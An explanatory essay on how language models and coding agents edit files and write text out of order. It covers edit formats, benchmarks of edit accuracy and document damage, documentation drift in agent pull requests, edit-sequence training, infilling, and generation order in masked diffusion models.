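Her README, a file that introduces a project to its readers, opens with "This script prints the bumblebee totals." She asks an agent to save the totals in a file with today's date instead. The agent writes this function and a call to it:

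```python
def save_totals(counts):
    totals = counts[["narrow", "wide"]].sum()
    totals.to_csv(f"totals-{date.today()}.csv")

save_totals(counts)
```

The whole session takes six steps:

| Step | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the script and the README | Both texts are in the context |
| 2 | Replace the `print` line with the new function and the call | The end of the script changes |
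| 3 | Run the script | Error: name 'date' is not defined |
| 4 | Replace `import pandas as pd` with the same line and `from datetime import date` | The top of the script changes |
| 5 | Run the script again | It saves the totals |
| 6 | Replace the first sentence of the README | "This script saves the bumblebee totals in a dated file." |

In the finished script, the import from step 4 is above the function from step 2, and nothing in the file shows that the import was missing at first. The agent only had to read the error message to learn that it needed `date`, which a model writing the script in one pass would have had to foresee. The agent also wrote the README sentence with the working function in its context, much as the ecologist writes her abstract with the paper in front of her.

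An edit can also fail because the text to be replaced doesn't match the file. *RealClawBench* (2026) describes a run in which this happened to GPT-5.5 while it was trying to fix a leak of sensitive information. The tool reported that it couldn't find the old text, so the model read the file again and then made the change. Various models attempted this task in a total of 44 runs, 18 of which succeeded.

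### What the model has to copy exactly

Agents change files mainly by rewriting the whole file, searching for a passage and replacing it, or writing a patch, which lists the lines to delete and add. The most common kind of patch is the unified diff.

| Format | What the model writes | What it has to get exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | The new version from beginning to end | Every line that should stay the same |
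| Search and replace | The old passage and the new one | The old passage, which must occur only once |
| Unified diff | Deleted and added lines, usually with some unchanged lines around them, under a header with line numbers | The deleted and unchanged lines, the marks in front of them and, for some tools, the line numbers |

To change c tokens in a file of N tokens, a model that rewrites the whole file must write N tokens. Search and replace takes about 2c, because the model writes both the old passage and the new one, so it uses fewer tokens when the edit changes less than half of the file. To correct a 25-token sentence in the ecologist's 6,000-token paper, the model would write about 50 tokens instead of 6,000.

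A unified diff has its own front matter, a header with line counts that the model writes before the lines themselves. For example, `@@ -1,3 +1,4 @@` means that three lines of the old file, starting at line 1, will become four lines in the new one.

*Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can write edits correctly when the change is already decided. For each of 1,000 real edits in five programming languages, models received the old and new versions of the file and had to write the difference. The table shows the share of answers that turned the old file into exactly the new one.

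| Model | Unified diff | Unified diff without line numbers | Search and replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82% | 83% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 69% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 44% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 23% | 17% | 68% |

Search and replace worked best for all but the smallest of these models. The researchers ignored wrong line numbers unless a passage occurred more than once, so wrong numbers can't explain most of the failures. Removing the numbers lowered the scores of three of the five models. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the numbers help a model keep its changes in file order, and that models have seen few diffs without them. Text that a model commits to early can apparently help organise what follows, even when nobody relies on its content.

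Results are much worse when a tool relies on line numbers. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on different output formats and tested it on five sets of Python tasks. The model solved 57.1% of the tasks on average when it rewrote the whole program, but only 37.7% when it wrote unified diffs, even though it saw numbered lines. It solved 54.4% with a format that located changes by their surrounding text and 57.3% with one that replaced whole functions.

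The savings were smaller than those estimated for the ecologist's paper because the programs were short. On 80 tasks with more than 300 tokens of code, a whole program took 648 tokens on average and the function format took 547. When Cheng and colleagues trained the model to choose whichever format was shorter, the average fell to 482 tokens with almost the same accuracy.

Some failures come from unfamiliar formats. The security researcher Can Bölük (2026), in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, had 16 models repair small bugs in JavaScript files from the React project. With the patch format that OpenAI uses for its coding agent, 50.7% of Grok 4's patches failed, as did 46.2% of GLM-4.7's. Bölük then labeled each line with a short code calculated from the line's content, so that a model could write "replace line 2:f1" without copying the line. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7% of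 the tasks with patches and 68.3% with the codes. Such a large gain reflects how badly that model handled the patch format more than it reflects the benefit of codes in general.

Other tools let the model name the function to change. In *CODESTRUCT*, by Kim, Hsu and colleagues (2026), a model can delete a 44-line function with a two-line command instead of copying it out. On 500 real software problems, the share of GPT-5 nano's attempts that produced no change fell from 46.6% to 7.2% with *CODESTRUCT*. The share of problems solved rose by 20.8 percentage points for this model, but only by 1.2 to 5 points for the larger ones.

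Edit formats that only insert or replace functions can't change the imports or constants at the top of a file, so *SWE-Tester* (2026) uses search and replace instead. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, finds that developers working independently have mostly made the same choice. Some agents add fallbacks for when the search text doesn't match exactly. Google's Gemini CLI first looks for an exact match, then for increasingly loose ones, and finally asks a model to repair the failed edit (*Harness Engineering*, 2026).

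### Damage to the rest of the text

A model can make the requested edit and still damage text it should have left alone. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures this with pairs of tasks in which the second undoes the first. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, then merge the files back into one ledger sorted by date. If it makes no mistakes, the result is equivalent to the original.

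The researchers tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields. After 20 edits, the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the documents' content. About 80% of the damage came from a few rounds in which the score dropped by at least ten points. Python code was an exception, and 17 of the 19 models kept it intact.

In the main experiment, models wrote out the changed files in full. Giving four of them tools for reading and writing files and running code didn't help. GPT-5.4 preserved 71.5% of the content without tools and 68.3% with them. Even with tools, the models often wrote out the files instead of running code to change them. Most of the tasks also involved reorganising a whole document, which is much harder than correcting a sentence in a summary. Models are also improving quickly at this. GPT-4o preserved only 14.7% of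 the content, and GPT-5.4 came out 16 months after the version of GPT-4o tested, so today's models probably do less damage.

Being able to go back also lets an agent undo good work, a mistake that a model writing in one pass can't make. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined failed attempts by SWE-agent, a system for repairing software. In 22.6% of them, the agent had reached the right code, and often edited it, but its final version abandoned or broke that earlier progress.

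### Learning from sequences of edits

Finished programs don't show the order in which someone wrote them. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024), in *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis*, created artificial sequences with a method called LintSeq. It uses a linter, a program that looks for errors in code without running it:

1. Delete a random line from a finished program.
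2. Run the linter on what is left.
3. If the deletion has caused new errors, delete the affected lines too, and check again until there are none.
4. Repeat this until the program is empty.
5. Reverse the order, so that the program grows from nothing, and write each step as an edit.

The researchers applied this to about 89,000 programs, making five sequences from each. They then trained two versions of each of six models, which had 150 million to 14 billion parameters. One version learned to write whole programs and the other a series of edits. The second version still produces its answer in one pass, and a program applies the edits afterwards. The table shows the share of tasks that the two smallest models solved.

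| Parameters and task set | First attempt, whole programs | First attempt, edits | Ten attempts, whole programs | Ten attempts, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million, HumanEval | 9.1% | 12.8% | 13.5% | 20.6% |
| 400 million, HumanEval | 11.3% | 13.4% | 18.5% | 20.9% |
| 150 million, MBPP | 11.5% | 13.6% | 21.6% | 24.4% |
| 400 million, MBPP | 15.5% | 19.4% | 22.2% | 29.9% |

Training on edits raised the four larger models' first-attempt scores by an average of 1.1 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the task set. Most first-attempt gains are uncertain because they are about as large as the margins of error, but the gains over ten attempts are larger and clearer. Piterbarg and colleagues conclude that models trained on edits write more varied programs, so another attempt is more likely to produce something new. When the researchers deleted lines at random instead of using the linter,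 the two small models solved about 30% fewer HumanEval tasks on the first attempt.

But LintSeq doesn't teach a model to go back and add a forgotten import. Deleting `from datetime import date` from the ecologist's script would cause an error in `save_totals`, so LintSeq would delete the lines that depend on the import in the same step. The reversed sequence therefore adds the import before the code that needs it or in the same step. The sequences also contain only insertions, so a model can't learn from them how to correct a README sentence or change a function signature.

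*AutoIndexer* (2026) describes a left-to-right model trained on chains of edits that add, delete and replace text. In one test, the model found the right place to edit in nearly 70% of drafts that contained a wrong or superfluous passage. When something was missing, it attempted an edit only 43% of the time, and 60% of those edits were in the right place. Omissions, such as a forgotten import or a limitation missing from an abstract, are harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong.

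Real editing histories record composition order better, but they are scarce. Public software projects keep histories of saved changes, but Piterbarg and colleagues point out that these histories show how often programmers save, not how they write. GitHub has recordings of finer steps. For *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's developers replayed edit histories to create examples in which one change leads to others elsewhere. The resulting model can complete a line at the cursor and, in the same response, update a check ten lines below. It writes short patches, while the earlier system rewrote a whole window of code around the cursor for nearby edits. A first version, which left completions at the cursor to a separate model, used 59% fewer output tokens than the earlier system, though suggestions appeared only 7% sooner. The final model, which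 also writes the completions, used 21% more output tokens than that first combination.

An agent's log already records edits in the order the agent made them. In the ecologist's session, the import comes after the function and the error message that led the agent to add it, so a model trained on the log learns to predict the import from both, whereas a model trained on the finished script has to predict it at the top of the file, before seeing the function. Logs also contain failed edits and correct work that the agent later undid, so developers have to choose carefully what to train on.

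### Front matter that goes stale

In October, the ecologist asks the agent to save percentages instead of totals. The agent changes the function, runs the script and stops when it works. The README still begins "This script saves the bumblebee totals in a dated file", which was true in September. Unlike a missing import, an outdated README doesn't cause an error when the script runs.

Even an agent that usually remembers its README will probably leave it wrong eventually. Suppose one edit in five makes a statement in the README untrue, and the agent corrects the statement half the time. Each edit then has a 10% chance of leaving an error behind. If nobody repairs these errors later, the chance that the README is still right after 20 edits is

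0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

*Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) covers 29,669 pull requests, or proposed changes to a project, made by five coding agents between December 2024 and August 2025. In 63.2% of them, the agent changed code without changing any documentation file. The share was 55% for new features and 77% each for bug fixes and refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. Among the agents, it ranged from 48% for Claude Code to 73% for Devin.

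These figures don't show how much documentation became wrong. Refactoring often requires no change to a README, and the researchers didn't count comments inside the code as documentation. They also had no comparable data for people. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026), which uses the same collection of pull requests, reports that agents changed documentation in 41.5% of cases and describes this as high compared with how often people update comments. Where the order was visible, agents usually changed the documentation after the code, as in the ecologist's session.

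Gaps in documentation also tend to last. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn followed each changed code file for up to 90 days. A later change to the file came with documentation in 48% of cases if the first change had, and in 24% if it hadn't. Part of this difference arises because habits differ between projects, but a smaller difference remained within the same project.

A stale opening can mislead the next agent that reads it. Many projects have an instruction file that agents read before they start work, and *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 441 company projects in which 74% of such files had never changed since someone added them. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, an instruction file still listed version 18 for 13 days. In another case, agents followed an outdated rule to write amounts of money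 as decimal fractions, although the existing code counted whole cents. The rule influenced the new code much as a wrong abstract influences the results section below it. The paper proposes adding a sentence that tells agents to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation.

The closest evidence for long reports comes from *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which five research agents were asked to revise their own reports, for example by adding a missing point or changing the format. The agents made more than 90% of the requested changes. But when they added a missing point, they weakened or removed an average of 31% of the points already in the report. When asked to change only the format, they still damaged 21%. Revisions could also undo earlier corrections, and after three rounds of feedback, Perplexity's agent had kept only 66% of all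 the changes requested.

The agents returned a complete new version each time, so these results apply more to rewriting than to small edits. The scores also cover whole reports and don't distinguish an outdated summary from a section that has lost content. Having a separate model revise the report, one better at following instructions, reduced the damage from 30% to 11% for OpenAI's agent. But citation accuracy fell by 30 percentage points with the separate model, compared with 22 without it.

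## Infilling and diffusion models that can write the opening later

An agent uses an editing command to return to the top of a file. Infilling lets a left-to-right model write an earlier passage after the text that follows it, by placing that passage at the end of the model's sequence.

To create training examples, developers cut a document into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, move the middle to the end, and mark where each part begins. The model still learns to predict the next token, but it reaches the middle after reading the text on both sides. Bavarian and colleagues trained models this way in 2022 (Lu, Elmoznino and colleagues, *Simplifying the Modeling of Arbitrary Conditionals in Natural Language*, 2026).

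The ecologist's chart script would look like this:

| Part | Content | Place in the file | Place in the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | A comment on what the script does | First | First |
| Middle | The import list | Second | Third |
| Suffix | All the code below the imports | Third | Second |

When the model writes the imports, its context includes the line with `datetime.date.today()` and no line that uses `np`, so it is likely to import `datetime` and leave out `numpy`. It can also write an abstract between an existing title and body. The task changes from P(abstract | title) to P(abstract | title, body), which is much easier when the abstract contains a figure like the 18%. Rearranging a published paper also turns it into an example of an abstract written last, regardless of when its author wrote the abstract.

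A model can also write an abstract from a finished body without infilling training, as in body-first generation. Infilling training gives the model practice at stopping where the existing text resumes, but infilling can't change the existing text.

### Later text in several places

Lu and colleagues' method, AC-GPT, can fill any number of gaps, whereas the method with a prefix and a suffix allows only one. AC-GPT copies all the known tokens to the start of the model's text, and each copy keeps its original position number. The model then fills the gaps from left to right and can use every copy, including copies of text that comes after the gap it is filling.

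The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B with this method and measured its perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss in nats. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

| What the model predicts | Ordinary fine-tuning | AC-GPT with later text |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps scattered through a text | 6.64 | 5.62 |
| One gap in the middle | 6.36 | 6.26 |

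Without the later text, AC-GPT scored 6.71 on the scattered gaps, so its advantage came from that text. The improvement for a single gap was only about 0.02 nats per token, compared with 0.17 for scattered gaps. Lu and colleagues suggest that single gaps differed too much from the training examples. Distance may also matter, because most tokens in a long gap are far from the text that follows it. An abstract might benefit more than an average gap, since the body contains the findings the abstract reports, but the researchers didn't test abstracts.

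They also trained small models from scratch, including σ-GPT, an earlier design that learns to predict tokens in shuffled orders. σ-GPT failed on every test. When they kept the design but had it predict the missing tokens from left to right, its perplexity on ordinary text was 18.8, close to a standard model's 17.9. Access to later text was useful, but learning to write in every order seems to have wasted the models' capacity.

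### Early experiments on generation order

Well before this, Ford, Duckworth and colleagues (2018) tested other orders in *The Importance of Generation Order in Language Modeling*. Their model wrote each sentence in two passes. The first pass wrote some of the words and left gaps for the second to fill. If the first pass wrote only function words, such as "the" and "in", the sentence "the farmer mowed the field in June" would start as "the _ _ the _ in _".

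| Words in the first pass | Perplexity on new sentences |
|---|---|
| Function words | 40.1 |
| Common words | 40.9 |
| All words, in a single pass | 41.7 |
| Content words | 42.4 |
| Rare words | 43.1 |
| An arbitrary half of the vocabulary | 45.2 |

Writing function words first worked better than the other two-pass orders, which goes against the idea of settling the topic before the phrasing. Ford and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to decide on a sentence's structure first, or that it may help to put off rare words because every later word depends on them. However, the two-pass models had more parameters than the single-pass one, and a single-pass model of equal size reached 39.7, slightly better than any two-pass model.

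*Non-Monotonic Sequential Text Generation* (Welleck, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that learns what order to write words in. The model first writes a word from anywhere in the sentence, then fills in the text to the left and right of that word by repeating the process on each side. For "how are you?", it might start with "are". Early in training, any word from the correct sentence counts as a good choice. The method then gradually favours the words to which the model gives higher probability.

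The model learned to start with the easiest decisions. It often wrote the full stop or a comma first, then a pronoun, and left nouns until later. When it had to complete sentences around three given words, it scored 44.7 on BLEU, a measure of word sequences shared with real sentences, against 14.3 for a left-to-right model. In translation from German to English, the left-to-right model scored higher, with 28.0 against 24.6. Both studies dealt with single sentences, so they show that order can matter but not whether an abstract should come last.

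### How a masked diffusion model writes

Masked diffusion models choose the order while they write. In training, a program hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. Writing takes four steps:

1. The program puts a row of masks after the prompt, each standing for one hidden token.
2. The model reads the whole row and calculates the probability of every possible token at each masked position.
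3. The program reveals some of the tokens, usually those with the highest probabilities.
4. The model reads the partly revealed text, and the program repeats steps 2 and 3 until no masks are left.

A two-sentence version of the hedgerow paper could develop like this:

| Round | Abstract | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wide hedgerows held _ more bumblebees. | We counted _ and _, a difference of _. |
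| 2 | Wide hedgerows held _ more bumblebees. | We counted 150 and 177, a difference of _. |
| 3 | Wide hedgerows held _ more bumblebees. | We counted 150 and 177, a difference of 18%. |
| 4 | Wide hedgerows held 18% more bumblebees. | We counted 150 and 177, a difference of 18%. |

The abstract comes first on the page, but its figure comes last in the order of composition.

Revealing several tokens at once is faster but can make them disagree. Suppose the model considers two papers equally likely, one with 18% in both the abstract and the results and one with 12% in both. If the program draws both figures in the same round, it draws each without regard to the other, and half the papers will contradict themselves. Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give the smallest possible loss from revealing tokens y₁ to yₙ together:

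loss = H(y₁) + … + H(yₙ) − H(y₁, …, yₙ)

H is the entropy, the average of ln(1/p). In the example, each figure has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The pair also has an entropy of 0.69 nats, because one figure determines the other. The loss is therefore 0.69 nats, and even a perfect model can avoid it only by revealing the figures in separate rounds.

### Different probabilities for the same text

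The chain rule implies that the order in which tokens are revealed shouldn't change the total probability of a finished text. Yao (2026) tested this in *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* with LLaDA2.1-mini, a 16-billion-parameter diffusion model. Yao gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 1,000 web texts and calculated the probability it assigned to the actual next 128 tokens for each of six orders of revealing them.

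The average log-probability ranged from −3.00 nats per token, when the model went from left to right, to −3.49. A difference of one nat is a factor of e (about 2.7) in probability, so 0.49 nats is a factor of about 1.6 per token, or about 10²⁷ over 128 tokens.

A pair of made-up figures shows why this is inconsistent. Suppose the model gives "18%" in the abstract a probability of 0.5, and then gives "18%" in the results 0.9. In the other order, it gives the figure in the results 0.4 and then the figure in the abstract 0.9:

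abstract first: 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.45

results first: 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.36

A single probability distribution would give the pair one probability, so these four numbers can't all come from the same distribution. With such a model, the order in which it writes the parts affects which papers it tends to write, as well as how hard they are to write.

The full 0.49 nats is an extreme case because the worst order always revealed the least expected of the correct tokens first, which requires already knowing the text. Yao also varied the order only within blocks of 32 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how much the probability would change if a whole abstract came after the body.

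### A drift back to left to right

When the program reveals the most probable tokens first, it works in nearly left-to-right order. In the first block of Yao's texts, the rank correlation between the two orders was 0.89, excluding end-of-text tokens. Yao explains that the position right after the existing text is usually the easiest to predict. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the model answered 54.8% of questions correctly when it revealed tokens from left to right, 53.1% with the most probable tokens first, and 19.6% in random order.

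Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model with 100 billion parameters. They compared every pair of tokens in a block:

τ = (pairs revealed in reading order − pairs revealed in reverse) ÷ all pairs

In maths, reasoning and code, τ was above 0.8. It dropped briefly at paragraph breaks and where the model moved from reasoning to the answer. The researchers interpret these drops as the model laying out the next part in advance. In Sudoku, where the easiest square can be anywhere, models tended to fill in easier squares first. *Why mask diffusion does not work* (Sun, Wen and Wang, 2025) goes further and calls the generation process "essentially autoregressive", meaning that it runs from left to right. *Learning Generation Orders for Masked Discrete Diffusion Models via Variational Inference* (2026) proposes a small extra network that learns the order instead.

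Choosing the most probable tokens first can also create a new kind of early commitment, in which the model fixes an answer's maximum length before writing most of its content. In one of Yao's short answers, the model had written only three words when it placed an end marker in the last position, with a probability of 0.50. It then filled the neighbouring positions with end markers too, seventeen in all, before returning to the middle of the answer.

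### Front matter in models that write block by block

Early diffusion models worked on the whole output at once, so in principle they could finalize an abstract after the body. But they needed a fixed output length and had to process every position in every round, as Mann, Fhima and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blurring the Block Boundaries*. Most recent large diffusion models divide the text into blocks, which they can fill in any order internally but must finish one at a time, in sequence.

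Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma uses blocks of 256 tokens, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). The ecologist's 6,000-token paper would take 24 blocks. Her 300-token abstract would fill the first block and part of the second, and the model would finish both long before it reached the results, so for a paper this long it has the same problem as a model that writes one token at a time. The chart script fits in one block, so the model could settle the imports after the code. LLaDA2.1, which usually uses blocks of 32 tokens, would have to finish most of the import list first.

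Mann and colleagues' method starts the next block before the current one is finished, which makes generation 11.5% to 14.5% faster. But the current block still can't use anything from the next one, so the overlap doesn't help the model base an earlier part on a later one.

### Whether revealed tokens can change

In a standard masked model, a revealed token is final. DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens rather than masks and predicts every position in the block again each round, so it can still change earlier choices within that block. In each round, it keeps its high-confidence predictions and replaces the others with new random tokens, as *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes. A block takes about 12 rounds on average and then joins the fixed context.

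*LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combines masks with editing. The model replaces a token it has already revealed if it gives a different token a high enough probability. The basic version edits only the current block, but an option called Multiple Block Editing lets the model revise earlier blocks after writing later ones. Of these models, this comes closest to the ecologist rewriting her abstract.

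With this option, the 100-billion-parameter model's average score on ten benchmarks rose from 70.7 to 72.7, and the number of tokens it produced per round fell from 5.8 to 5.1. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 44.1 to 46.5. Bie and colleagues don't report how far back the edits reached or whether they corrected openings. The editing rule replaces a token with another in the same position. It could change "four sites" to "three sites", but to add a forgotten import, the model would have to shift every token below it.

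### Code and long documents

On code, the best diffusion models score close to left-to-right models of the same generation. The table shows the scores Bie and colleagues report for LLaDA2.1-flash in its more careful mode and for two left-to-right models.

| Benchmark | LLaDA2.1-flash | Qwen3-30B | Ling-flash-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 89.6 | 87.9 | 87.6 |
| MultiPL-E | 73.3 | 70.7 | 65.8 |
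| BigCodeBench | 39.2 | 41.5 | 40.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 45.4 | 46.4 | 52.5 |

Zhong and colleagues tested eight earlier diffusion models on 58 benchmarks and found that they performed worse than left-to-right models of similar size. The ones that came closest used small blocks. One of them, OpenPangu-7B-Diffusion, worked in blocks of four tokens and revealed one token at a time, which leaves almost no freedom to write an opening later. DiffusionGemma also performs worse than Gemma 4, the left-to-right model it is based on, but it can write about 1,500 tokens per second. Developers say they build these models mainly for speed, rather than for the freedom to write in another order.

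There is much less evidence about long documents, because most of these benchmarks require answers, solutions or short programs. Zhong and colleagues did find a few outputs in which the model repeated itself until it filled its entire window of about 32,000 tokens. In these, it revealed five to seven times as many tokens per round as usual, in almost no consistent order.
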